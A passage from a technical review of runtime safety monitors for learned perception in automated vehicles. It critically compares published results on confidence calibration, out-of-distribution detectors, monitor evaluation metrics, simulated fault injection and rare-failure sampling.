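*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The largest of these numbers, the confidence score, depends only on how far the top raw score is above the others. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98.2%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%.

To check whether these percentages are calibrated, a tester groups the outputs by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but also overconfident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 reduces the top class's lead from 8 to 4, which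 lowers the confidence from 99.97% to 98.2%. The same class stays on top, so every wrong answer remains wrong. With two classes, the images also keep their order by confidence, so a monitor that hands off the least confident 2% picks the same images as before.

A perfectly calibrated network must make some confident errors. Suppose it classifies 100,000 images, half with 99.8% confidence and half with 98.2%. It must then make 100 errors in the first half and 900 in the second. If it made fewer in the first half, its confidence there would be too low.

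Calibration also holds only for images that resemble the held-out ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a common type of network becomes almost certain about inputs far from its training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes the raw scores with a linear formula in each. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region, where the top score's lead grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. Pixel values have a maximum, so no camera produces inputs that extreme. The proof shows that a network can be highly confident about unfamiliar inputs, but not how often this matters on the road.

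### What a 90% detection rate can hide

The learned component makes 1,000 errors on the 100,000 images above, 100 of them with high confidence. A monitor that catches only the other 900 catches 90% of the errors but none of the highly confident ones. If only those 100 errors are dangerous, the monitor catches no dangerous errors.

The monitor also raises false alarms on 2% of the 99,000 correct images, causing 1,980 needless handoffs. Fewer than a third of its 2,880 alarms are therefore justified. At ten images a second, the test set represents less than three hours of driving, with a needless handoff every five seconds on average.

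A hundred confident errors is also a small sample. If a monitor caught all of them, the test would show, with 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 3% of such errors. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, it would have to catch 299 out of 299. Collecting that many errors would take about 300,000 images, and more if many of the errors came from the same few scenes.

### Confidence thresholds

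A monitor with a confidence threshold can't, by definition, catch a confident error, but confidence scores do separate errors from correct answers fairly well. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for one vision network on the standard test photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection, which means the wrong output had the higher score in about one pair in eight. The AUROC fell to 0.68 on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find especially hard.

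Changes in confidence over time carry some extra information. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) checks whether a detector's outputs are consistent from frame to frame. In one scene with a partly hidden pedestrian, the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames and then recovered. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have missed the dip, but a rule that flags sudden drops can detect it.

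The monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures. In the other two, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor's rules did not cover this. The paper calls the problem "a specification gap, not a monitor failure", which is a fair description of the code, but the errors still went undetected. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 observations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

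### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors try to recognise images unlike the training data, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. They could in principle catch a network's confident errors on unfamiliar kinds of image, but most rely on the network's own scores or internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these often lack the information needed to identify such images. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two. An aeroplane may happen to share some of those features with one of the animals, and the network will then confidently classify it as that animal.

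Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its internal features could be used to identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because the network had not needed to learn to tell dogs from cats. Larger networks have the same weakness. Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors based on output scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when their thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Detection improved only slowly with scale. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, an advantage no real monitor has. Even with the largest model's features, it fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC.

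Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would raise false alarms and miss some errors, because networks classify many unfamiliar images correctly and some familiar ones wrongly. Shin and Kim tested how well such detectors find errors, averaging over 77 sets of altered or unusual images. For their main network, plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.854. A detector that measured the distance to the nearest training images scored 0.494, and a related one scored 0.423. Scores below 0.5 mean that the detectors tended to rate misclassified images as more familiar than correctly classified ones.

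Their own detector, CANARY, uses information that the confidence score leaves out. The network represents each image as 768 numbers, and the confidence score reduces these to one, so at any point the representation can change slightly in 767 independent directions without affecting the score. CANARY first removes the 512 directions in which the training images vary most. It then measures how far the image is from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the confidence score.

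This raised the average AUROC from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the main network, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for the network whose confidence was least useful for predicting its errors. CANARY was almost never worse than confidence alone, but the gains are small. AUROC also covers errors at every confidence level, so it does not show how many of the most confident errors CANARY would catch. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class. If the pallet leaves no trace in the network's features, the image of the occupied lane looks typical of an empty lane, and CANARY would miss the error.

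### Operating conditions and predicted errors

A check of operating conditions tests whether the vehicle is in a situation it was designed for. Engineers call these situations the operational design domain. The check does not use the network's confidence, so it can catch a confident error outside the domain. It misses every error inside the domain, so it would let the car drive on toward the pallet if the domain includes clear nights.

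A designer can also train a second model to predict when the primary will fail. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs. They took 4,110 images and added haze and blur at five levels each, which produced 25 versions of the set. They labelled each version by the sign reader's accuracy on it: normal driving above 70%, reduced speed from 40% to 70%, and an end to automated driving below 40%. The second model learned to assign these labels to single images and got 92% right.

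The monitor can therefore recognise haze and blur that would make the sign reader unreliable, even if the sign reader's confidence stays high. But every image in a version has the same label, whether or not the sign reader read it correctly. The sign reader misread about 80 of the clean images (2%), and the monitor learned to label them all normal. In a version with 71% accuracy, the monitor learned the same label for more than a thousand errors. The 92% is also probably too high, because Vardal and colleagues divided the images at random, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and the test data.

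A model that predicts individual errors would need a label for each image. It could learn to recognise confident errors only if its training set contained enough similar ones, and it would need a new training set if the primary were retrained.

### A benchmark of 79 datasets

Developers often test monitors on data they chose themselves, so independent comparisons are valuable. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) built 79 test sets from images of traffic signs and everyday objects. They added new classes, noise, severe sensor faults, changes such as snow and fog, and adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to fool a network. One monitor examined the input image, another the network's internal values, and a third the network's output.

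The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. The overall conclusion was that the monitors did no better than chance. On images of new classes, their scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. The exceptions were erratic. The input monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog.

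The monitors also lowered performance on ordinary images. On familiar data, the traffic-sign classifier scored 0.96 alone but only between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor cancelled the outputs it flagged, because many of the cancelled outputs were correct.

This is strong evidence against trusting a monitor's published score on new data, but weaker evidence about monitors in general. The classifier had about 100,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Ferreira and colleagues also had to choose some thresholds themselves, and in one test the output monitor flagged 99% of the familiar signs, which suggests a badly placed threshold as much as a weak signal. In Shin and Kim's tests on larger networks, plain confidence does much better than chance, but several detectors of unfamiliar inputs still do not.

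### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A detection rate doesn't show what a monitor costs, and a correlation coefficient doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three numbers instead. Let *S* be a score for how safe the events after an image are, and *M* a score for how well the vehicle then carries out its task. Averaged over all images,

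- safety gain = *S*(primary with monitor) − *S*(primary alone);
- residual hazard = *S*(perfect primary) − *S*(primary with monitor);
- availability cost = *M*(primary alone) − *M*(primary with monitor).

In the simplest version, every error counts as equally dangerous. Safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and availability cost is the share on which it raises a false alarm. The monitor in the worked example has a safety gain of 0.009, a residual hazard of 0.001 and an availability cost of 0.0198. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the primary's error rate, so their sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same primary and images.

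### Monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied this simple version to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways it had not seen before.

The first of their three monitors checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal approach. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, fine detail and number of edges, and rejected images with values that were rare in the training data. The third compared the network's internal values for each detected runway with those from correct detections. The last column of the table gives the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random, calculated from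 the other figures.

| Monitors used | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. The first two monitors barely beat random rejection, and most of their combined gain comes from rejecting so many images. Only the monitor of internal values clearly beat random rejection, catching nearly twice as many errors.

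The monitors' ranking changed when the team altered the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With light noise, the monitor for unfamiliar images caught every error but also rejected almost every correct output. With heavy noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and the monitor of internal values caught only 6% of those failures. That monitor examines detections, so, as with a missed pallet, it may have had nothing to examine when the network found no runway.

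Dario and colleagues count confident and hesitant errors together, so their figures don't show how many confident errors any of the monitors caught.

### A monitor with readable rules

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor whose reasons a person can read. Its fuzzy rules, which can apply partly rather than fully, link weather, scene, time of day and image quality to missed objects. One rule might connect dark, low-contrast images of city streets at night with unreliable detection. The test compared the monitor with three other learned monitors and a random one on driving images from a public dataset.

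The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the other monitors did. For missed objects of any kind, the fuzzy monitor caught about 4% of the errors, with a safety gain of 0.018, a residual hazard of 0.397 and an availability cost of 0.014. The random monitor had a safety gain of 0.202 and an availability cost of 0.236. The fuzzy monitor's availability cost was low because it rarely intervened.

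Salvi and colleagues also did a count limited to hazardous misses, in which the detector failed to detect a stopped car ahead. On this count, the fuzzy monitor had a safety gain of 0.0, a residual hazard of 0.005 and an availability cost of 0.032. Given the size of the test set, the monitor missed all of the roughly 11 hazardous errors. A neural network caught most of them, but at an availability cost of 0.77. Salvi and colleagues attribute the fuzzy monitor's low gain to their having already restricted the detector to conditions in which it works reliably. This explanation is hard to accept for misses in general, since the detector still missed something in about 40% of the images.

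For missed objects, the sum of safety gain and residual hazard should be the same for all five monitors, but it ranges from 0.396 to 0.475, so small differences in the results of Salvi and colleagues mean little. The rules may still help engineers decide where a car should drive, which does not depend on catching single errors.

### Timing and the fallback's response

An alarm can't change what happens next in a recording, and many image collections don't even contain sequences. Ferreira and colleagues presented isolated images in random order, so there is no way to tell whether an alarm came in time.

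Alarm timing can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose the car approaches the pallet at 15 m/s and records ten images a second, starting at 60 m, for a total of 40 images before the collision. Under the braking rule worked out earlier, the car can stop in time only if the alarm comes at 28.1 m or more. A monitor that flags the last 18 images scores 45%, but its first alarm comes too late. If one alarm is enough to trigger the fallback, the car would stop in time with a monitor that flags a single image at 51 m and scores 2.5%. With an image sequence and measured distances, a tester could at least record when the first alarm came.

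Guerin and colleagues show that a monitor can score well on individual images but perform much worse when its alarms stop the car. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while the team disturbed the camera image in various ways. The monitor did well when scored image by image, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Over 53 full runs, however, it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut the car's availability by 80%. Each alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so an early false alarm could eliminate nearly the whole trip. Even the figure of four prevented accidents is optimistic, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

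Their test of a drone choosing an emergency landing site measures the fallback's effects without a simulator. The monitor re-examined possible sites at higher resolution and caught about 80% of the unsafe ones, but it reduced the hazard at the place where the drone would finally land by only about a third. If the monitor rejected every site, the drone opened a parachute where it was, possibly above a road. A false alarm could therefore make the landing more dangerous, which a count of detected errors would not show.

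A monitor can also predict danger instead of error. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, point out that a car's perception system may misclassify a horse-drawn carriage as a truck while the car still keeps a safe distance. Their monitor for a taxiing aircraft forecasts how close the aircraft will come to a limit of 5 m from the centre line, and acts on the pessimistic end of the forecast. The best model they compared was most accurate when it forecast only as far ahead as the minimum reaction time, which leaves no time to spare if the fallback responds slowly.

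A forecast like this can expose a confident error through its effect on the aircraft's path, because satellite navigation measures the true distance from the centre line.

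## Simulation tests with injected errors and searched-for failures

In a simulator, testers can make the car's detector miss the pallet at any chosen moment and then watch how the monitor and brakes respond. The test is closed-loop, so an alarm slows the car, which changes its later camera images. Testers also know where the pallet is, so they can tell whether the car needed the handoff.

### How to create a confident error

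Errors are easiest to insert in the list of objects that the detector sends to the planner. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) built software that can remove a real object from this list, add a phantom one, shift or rotate positions, hide everything in one sector of the view, or delay the whole list. To reproduce the pallet case, a tester deletes one entry from every list for a few seconds. The planner then receives a normal list that shows an empty lane.

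The tester must make sure the error shows no sign of doubt. Deleting an object does this automatically, because a missing object has no confidence score. To shift an object, the tester changes its coordinates and keeps its original score. To freeze an output, the tester repeats an old object list and gives each copy a new time stamp, because a simple check for fresh data would catch the old ones. The error also has to be plausible. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) set false speeds and positions to half or double the current value, because the driving software might have recognised anything more extreme as an error.

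Where the tester injects an error limits what the test can reveal about the monitor. If the tester deletes the pallet only from the primary's list, the lidar monitor still receives perfect data, so the tester is assuming that the two are independent. Bansal and colleagues' replayed commands worked this way. To find out whether one cause can make both miss the pallet, the tester has to alter the raw camera and lidar data, which requires a more realistic simulator and much more computing.

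### What to vary and what to record

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes each injected error by the variable it changes, its size, the condition that starts it and its duration. Its 360 simulations cover three types of error, two starting positions and six driving scenarios, with ten repetitions of each combination. A complete handoff test also varies the speed, the environment and the rule for returning control. Four types of error, five onset times, four durations, four speeds and five environments make 1,600 combinations. Testing each with and without automatic return to the primary doubles that to 3,200, and repeating each test ten times takes 32,000 runs.

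When a fault starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle command for 30 consecutive frames in two driving systems. NVIDIA's software compensated by braking afterwards. In a run with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, a fault of the same length came so late that the car had no time to stop.

Some simulated handoffs leave out the hardest part. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) sends the driver a takeover request 7.96 seconds into the simulation and checks whether the car stops safely if the driver doesn't respond. This tests everything after the alarm, but the script supplies the alarm. With a confident error, the monitor has to raise it, so the test should keep a record of every stage:

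| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the start of the error until the monitor's measurements show the danger |
| Decision | Time of the alarm, with the car's speed and distance at that moment |
| Transfer | When the primary's last command and the fallback's first one reach the brakes |
| Recovery | Smallest distance to any obstacle, hardest braking, and where the car stops |
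| Return | Whether the error was still present when the primary regained control |

Each combination also needs comparison runs with the same traffic. A run with the error and no monitor shows whether the error was dangerous. If that run ends in a crash and the run with the monitor doesn't, the monitor has caught a dangerous error. A run with the monitor and no error shows whether the monitor raises false alarms.

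Published test reports seldom include such tests. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), which describes a test system for a self-driving racing car, found that the reports it reviewed mainly covered normal driving and did not mention injected faults.

### Which injected errors cause collisions

Nascimento and colleagues tested their injection software on a simulated car that had to cross a junction through gaps between five cars with the right of way. They ran 8,695 simulations with the software off and 9,661 with it on. The car had no monitor or fallback, so the results show which errors create a need for a handoff. With the software off, the odds of a collision were about 1 in 100.

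| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 |
| Hidden sector of the view | 4.9 |
| Rotated positions | 2.5 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The effects varied widely around these averages. Rotating the perceived positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while no rotation to the left had a detectable effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect. When the missed or phantom vehicle was the third in the line of traffic, the odds fell to about a quarter of their normal value. Injecting an error therefore doesn't guarantee a demand.

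The odds also understate the danger of an error once it occurs. For errors described as permanent, the software randomly determined once, at the start of each run, whether to inject an error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, only about 18% of these runs contained an error.

This dilution makes another result hard to believe. The average closest distance between the cars was 8.62 m with the software off and 1.73 m less in the runs with permanent errors. Even if every run that contained an error had a closest distance of zero, the average would have fallen by only about 1.57 m, so something else must have differed between the two groups of runs. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors were activated.

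### Disturbances on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues (journal version 2026) trained their two networks in simulation but tested the handoff on real machines. When they pushed the pendulum, the network's response moved it towards a fall. The monitor handed control to the fallback and later returned it to the network. This demonstrates a complete handoff, but the trigger was a push that the monitor could measure directly.

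In 10,000 samples, a full cycle between the two virtual machines, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The control period was 4 milliseconds, so the slowest cycle finished with only 0.02 milliseconds to spare. A slightly larger network could miss that deadline, and the monitor would then hand off because of a missing command, even if the pendulum was stable.

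They also used simulation to check the ellipsoid that triggers the handoff. They sampled states on its boundary, varied the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed. They acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

On the rover, the two outer safety zones limited the speed to 1.5 and 1 metres per second. In the run with doubled speed commands, the rover began to weave in the straight part of the corridor, which brought the walls into these zones. Nesti and colleagues suggest that the network had never driven that fast in training. The injected error thus caused further bad behaviour by the network, an effect that a test on recorded data can't reproduce.

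The study recorded no false alarms and no missed obstacles, but it consists mostly of single demonstrations and reports no failure rates. Adding two metres to all three lidar distances before they reached the network and the monitor would have tested an error that both share.

### Detecting a problem and recovering from it

If a monitor detects 90% of dangerous errors in time and the fallback succeeds in 80% of those cases, the system handles 72% of the errors. A perfect monitor would raise this only to 80%. A single success rate for the whole system doesn't show whether the monitor or the fallback needs work.

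In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach a goal before its fuel ran out. They injected errors into the planner's high-level commands, for example by making it skip a checkpoint. The car can skip a checkpoint without coming near another vehicle, so a monitor that checks only for collisions would not catch the error. Their monitor predicts the result of each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. The fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

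Each method was run 108 times. Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. With a conventional Simplex monitor, which detected none of the mission errors, it also completed 44%. With the new monitor, it completed 73%. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a neural network trained for highway driving issued the commands, and the new monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

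Tsai and Hariri then analysed 30 runs in which the car failed despite the new monitor. The fallback had already been activated in all 30. Of these, 24 involved a driving-safety failure and 21 took place in dense traffic. The monitor detected the mission error late or not at all in only nine runs. Tsai and Hariri conclude that most of the remaining failures happened because the fallback could not recover, and the 21 runs without a detection problem support this conclusion.

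The fallback activated in all 30 runs, but this is limited evidence that it works, because a fallback that starts too late also counts as activated. The analysis also does not show whether the fallback caused some of the safety failures, for instance by slowing down in dense traffic. Repeating the 30 runs without the monitor would help to answer this.

The clearest evidence comes from varying how many steps ahead the monitor looked:

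| Steps ahead | Future mission errors detected | Missions completed | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 52% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 94% | 54% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 86% | 72% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 78% | 73% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 75% | 73% | 5.5 |

The car completed the fewest missions at the setting with the highest detection rate. With a short look-ahead, the monitor reacted when the car had few ways left to recover, and then had to intervene repeatedly.

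Tsai and Hariri also measured false alarms in runs without injected errors. The monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, with no steady trend as the look-ahead grew. The reported averages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting. That would be too few to choose between the settings.

The fallback's design also affects the outcome. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that safety after a fault depends on when the vehicle begins its stopping manoeuvre and how it stops. Good results with a fallback that brakes in its lane are therefore weak evidence about how safe one that pulls over would be.

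### Sampling rare failures

Testers who choose the errors themselves may never try the combination that defeats the monitor. Random simulation avoids this but needs very many runs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in ahead. They added random errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. This shows only, with 95% confidence, that it would crash in fewer than 0.15% of such runs.

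Suppose a failure occurs in a share *P* of runs. After *N* runs, the relative error of the estimated share is about

√((1 − *P*) / (*NP*)).

If *P* is one in a million, estimating it with an error of 10% requires about 100 million runs, of which about 100 would fail. At 47 seconds per run, as in the truck simulation, the runs would take about 150 years on one machine.

Importance sampling reduces the number by making failures common and then correcting for it:

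1. The tester writes down how likely each disturbance *x* is in real operation. This is the distribution *p*(*x*).
2. The tester chooses a second distribution, *q*(*x*), that produces dangerous disturbances more often.
3. The simulator runs *N* times with disturbances drawn from *q*.
4. Each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. The sum of these weights, divided by *N*, is the estimated failure probability.

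In an ideal scheme, failures occur in a tenth of the runs and all have the same weight. With 0.1 in place of *P*, the formula shows that 900 runs are enough for a 10% error. About 90 of them end in failure, each with a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. The estimate is 90 × 0.00001/900, or one in a million. The 900 runs would take about 12 hours.

The ideal scheme requires the tester to know roughly where the failures are. Suppose half of the failure probability comes from fog and half from low sun, but *q* produces mostly fog and leads to a low-sun failure only once in a million runs. A test of 900 runs will almost certainly contain no low-sun failures, and its estimate will be about half the true value, with no sign of the error in the results. If one does occur, its weight of 0.5 raises the estimate to more than 500 times the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*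 (2026), a study of language models, calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when failures are frequent in the sample.

Newer methods let a program learn *q*. Warner and colleagues used one called diffusion-based failure sampling. It started with 500 random runs, kept the 30% in which the vehicles came closest, and trained a generative model to produce similar disturbances. It then repeated the process with 500 disturbances from the model. In a final test of 300 runs, the truck crashed nine times. The disturbances were about as likely as those in ordinary random runs, so the method was not just producing unrealistically large errors. Warner and colleagues did not weight the crashes, so they give no failure probability.

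Other recent work focuses on the estimate. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses an invertible neural network to map the disturbances into a space where failures are easier to sample, and tests the method on simulated racing cars and an aircraft system that avoids hitting the ground. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds *q* from simple distributions for problems with many variables. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds an accuracy guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs.

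### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. In the version that Warner and colleagues used for the truck, a program learns by reinforcement learning to disturb the simulation:

1. At each time step, the program chooses an error *a* in the other vehicle's perceived position.
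2. It receives a reward of log *p*(*a*), which is lower for less likely errors.
3. If the run ends without a crash, it receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. Near misses therefore guide the search before it has found any crash.
4. The program adjusts its choices and tries again.

Because the logarithms of the probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product, the most likely sequence of errors earns the highest total reward among runs that end in a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to road vehicles and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more probable failures than the earlier search method did.

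After training, the program made the truck crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. It also caused a crash in every run when Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point five metres closer or further away. But its errors were much less likely than those from the diffusion method, and most of the crashes followed a similar pattern.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, including many that no driver could avoid. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

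Unavoidable crashes are of little use in testing a handoff. Avoiding four of the nine crashes that the diffusion method found would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which was more than the truck could manage. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. The time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact, so a monitor with accurate distances might have had about two seconds to act.

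Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. Testers could use it to compare a car that relies on its monitor with one that brakes as soon as the injected error begins. If only the first car crashes, they have found a missed handoff, because braking earlier would have prevented the crash.

### Bayesian fault injection

Jha and colleagues wanted to find when a single wrong value would cause an accident. Each of their Apollo scenarios had 2,400 camera frames, and they considered 41 types of fault, such as a vanished obstacle or full throttle. That makes 98,400 possible injections per scenario. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would take 615 days.

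Their method uses a quick prediction to decide which injections deserve a full simulation:

1. The simulator runs each scenario without faults and records the software's internal values in every frame.
2. A Bayesian network, a model of how each value influences the others, learns from runs with and without random faults.
3. For every frame, the program sets one value to its faulty version and predicts how the car will be moving in the next frame.
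4. It calculates δ, the distance to the nearest obstacle or lane boundary minus the distance the car needs to stop. It keeps the fault if δ was positive before the injection and is zero or negative afterwards.
5. The simulator then tests only the faults that remain.

The prediction step took less than four hours and selected 561 faults from three scenarios. Simulating them took another 54 hours, and 460 of them caused a hazard. None of about 5,000 random injections had caused one. The dangerous faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. In many of these frames, the software was first registering a pedestrian, and the selected faults deleted the pedestrian or changed the classification. These faults are instances of the pallet problem, although the program was not instructed to look for it.

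The study also provides some evidence that independent checks help. Deleting obstacles did less harm to NVIDIA's software than to Apollo. Jha and colleagues attribute this partly to a separate network in NVIDIA's system that detects free road space and can compensate for a missing object. The two systems drove in different scenarios, which weakens the comparison.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses a similar shortcut. Its method forecasts near misses during ordinary simulated drives, then returns to those moments and makes small changes to the scene. These changes turned many of the near misses into failures.

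### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

The truck's 94.6% crash rate measures how well the search program learned to cause crashes, and can't be used to estimate how often the truck would crash in service. The 460 hazards that Jha and colleagues found do not give a failure rate either, because nobody knows how often each of the 41 faults would occur.

When a search finds a dangerous case, engineers can repair the monitor or change its threshold. If it finds none, dangerous cases may still exist among those it did not test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* notes that such methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

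To estimate how often failures will occur, a tester needs realistic error probabilities as well as examples of failures. If the tester assumes that the detector misses pallets a tenth as often as it really does, the estimated rate of crashes from missed pallets will be a tenth of the true rate. Running more simulations will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

Many simulated crashes result from planning errors or from other drivers, and finding more of them reveals little about the monitor. A search that tests the handoff should therefore count a failure only if the primary's error was dangerous, the fallback could still have prevented the crash when the error began, and the car crashed anyway.

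### Whether simulated errors resemble real ones

The main objection to all these tests is that the simulator may not resemble the real world and the injected errors may not resemble real errors. There is good evidence for the first concern. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot stayed within one metre of its path in a simple simulation but strayed by up to 11 m in reality. Warner and colleagues say they have not explored the gap between simulation and reality for their truck. Basic timing can also differ. In CARLA tests, Bansal and colleagues collected lidar data only twice a second, whereas the rover's real lidar delivered it ten times a second. At the slower rate, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m between scans.

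Nascimento and colleagues answer the second doubt by arguing that an error's effect matters more than its cause. Dirt on a lens, a software fault and an unfamiliar object can all remove a vehicle from the detector's list, and the planner receives the same list in each case. This is a good argument when testing the planner and the brakes, but it doesn't extend to the monitor, because the cause determines whether the monitor still works. Dirt on a camera leaves a lidar monitor unaffected, while fog may impair both the camera and the lidar.

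Warner and colleagues treat their simulated errors as an upper limit, so they don't need to imitate a particular sensor. They assume that the error in the other vehicle's position grows with distance, with a standard deviation of 2 m at 50 m ahead. They argue that if a real sensor is at least this accurate, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. That would follow if smaller errors were always safer, but Nascimento and colleagues found more collisions with a hidden sector of 50° than with one of 60°. Warner and colleagues' error model also draws a new random error at each time step and never removes the other vehicle, whereas a detector that misses a pallet may keep missing it until the car arrives.

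A more direct approach is to learn the errors from a real perception system. *CoPEM* (2022) defines a perception error model as a program that takes the true scene *W* and returns the perceived scene *W* + *E*, where *E* is the error. One part of the model determines whether each object is detected, and another determines the errors in its measured position and other properties. Both can depend on conditions such as distance. *PEM* (2023) models the sensors and perception software together, so testers don't need a separate model of each sensor.

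Speed is a large part of the appeal of injecting errors. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) argues that physically realistic sensor simulation takes too much computing to run in real time. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that trained error models of lidar detectors reduced the computing needed for driving tests in CARLA and kept the results accurate, judged by the car's driving and perception.

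That result concerns typical behaviour, and confident errors on dangerous objects are rare. A model trained on ordinary recordings will have few examples of them and may reproduce them badly. A model of the camera alone will also omit any link between the camera's errors and the lidar's, making the monitor look better than it is. Testers would need recordings of both systems observing the same scenes, including enough scenes where the primary was wrong. They would also have to refit the model after retraining the primary.

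## How retraining the primary changes what the monitor must catch

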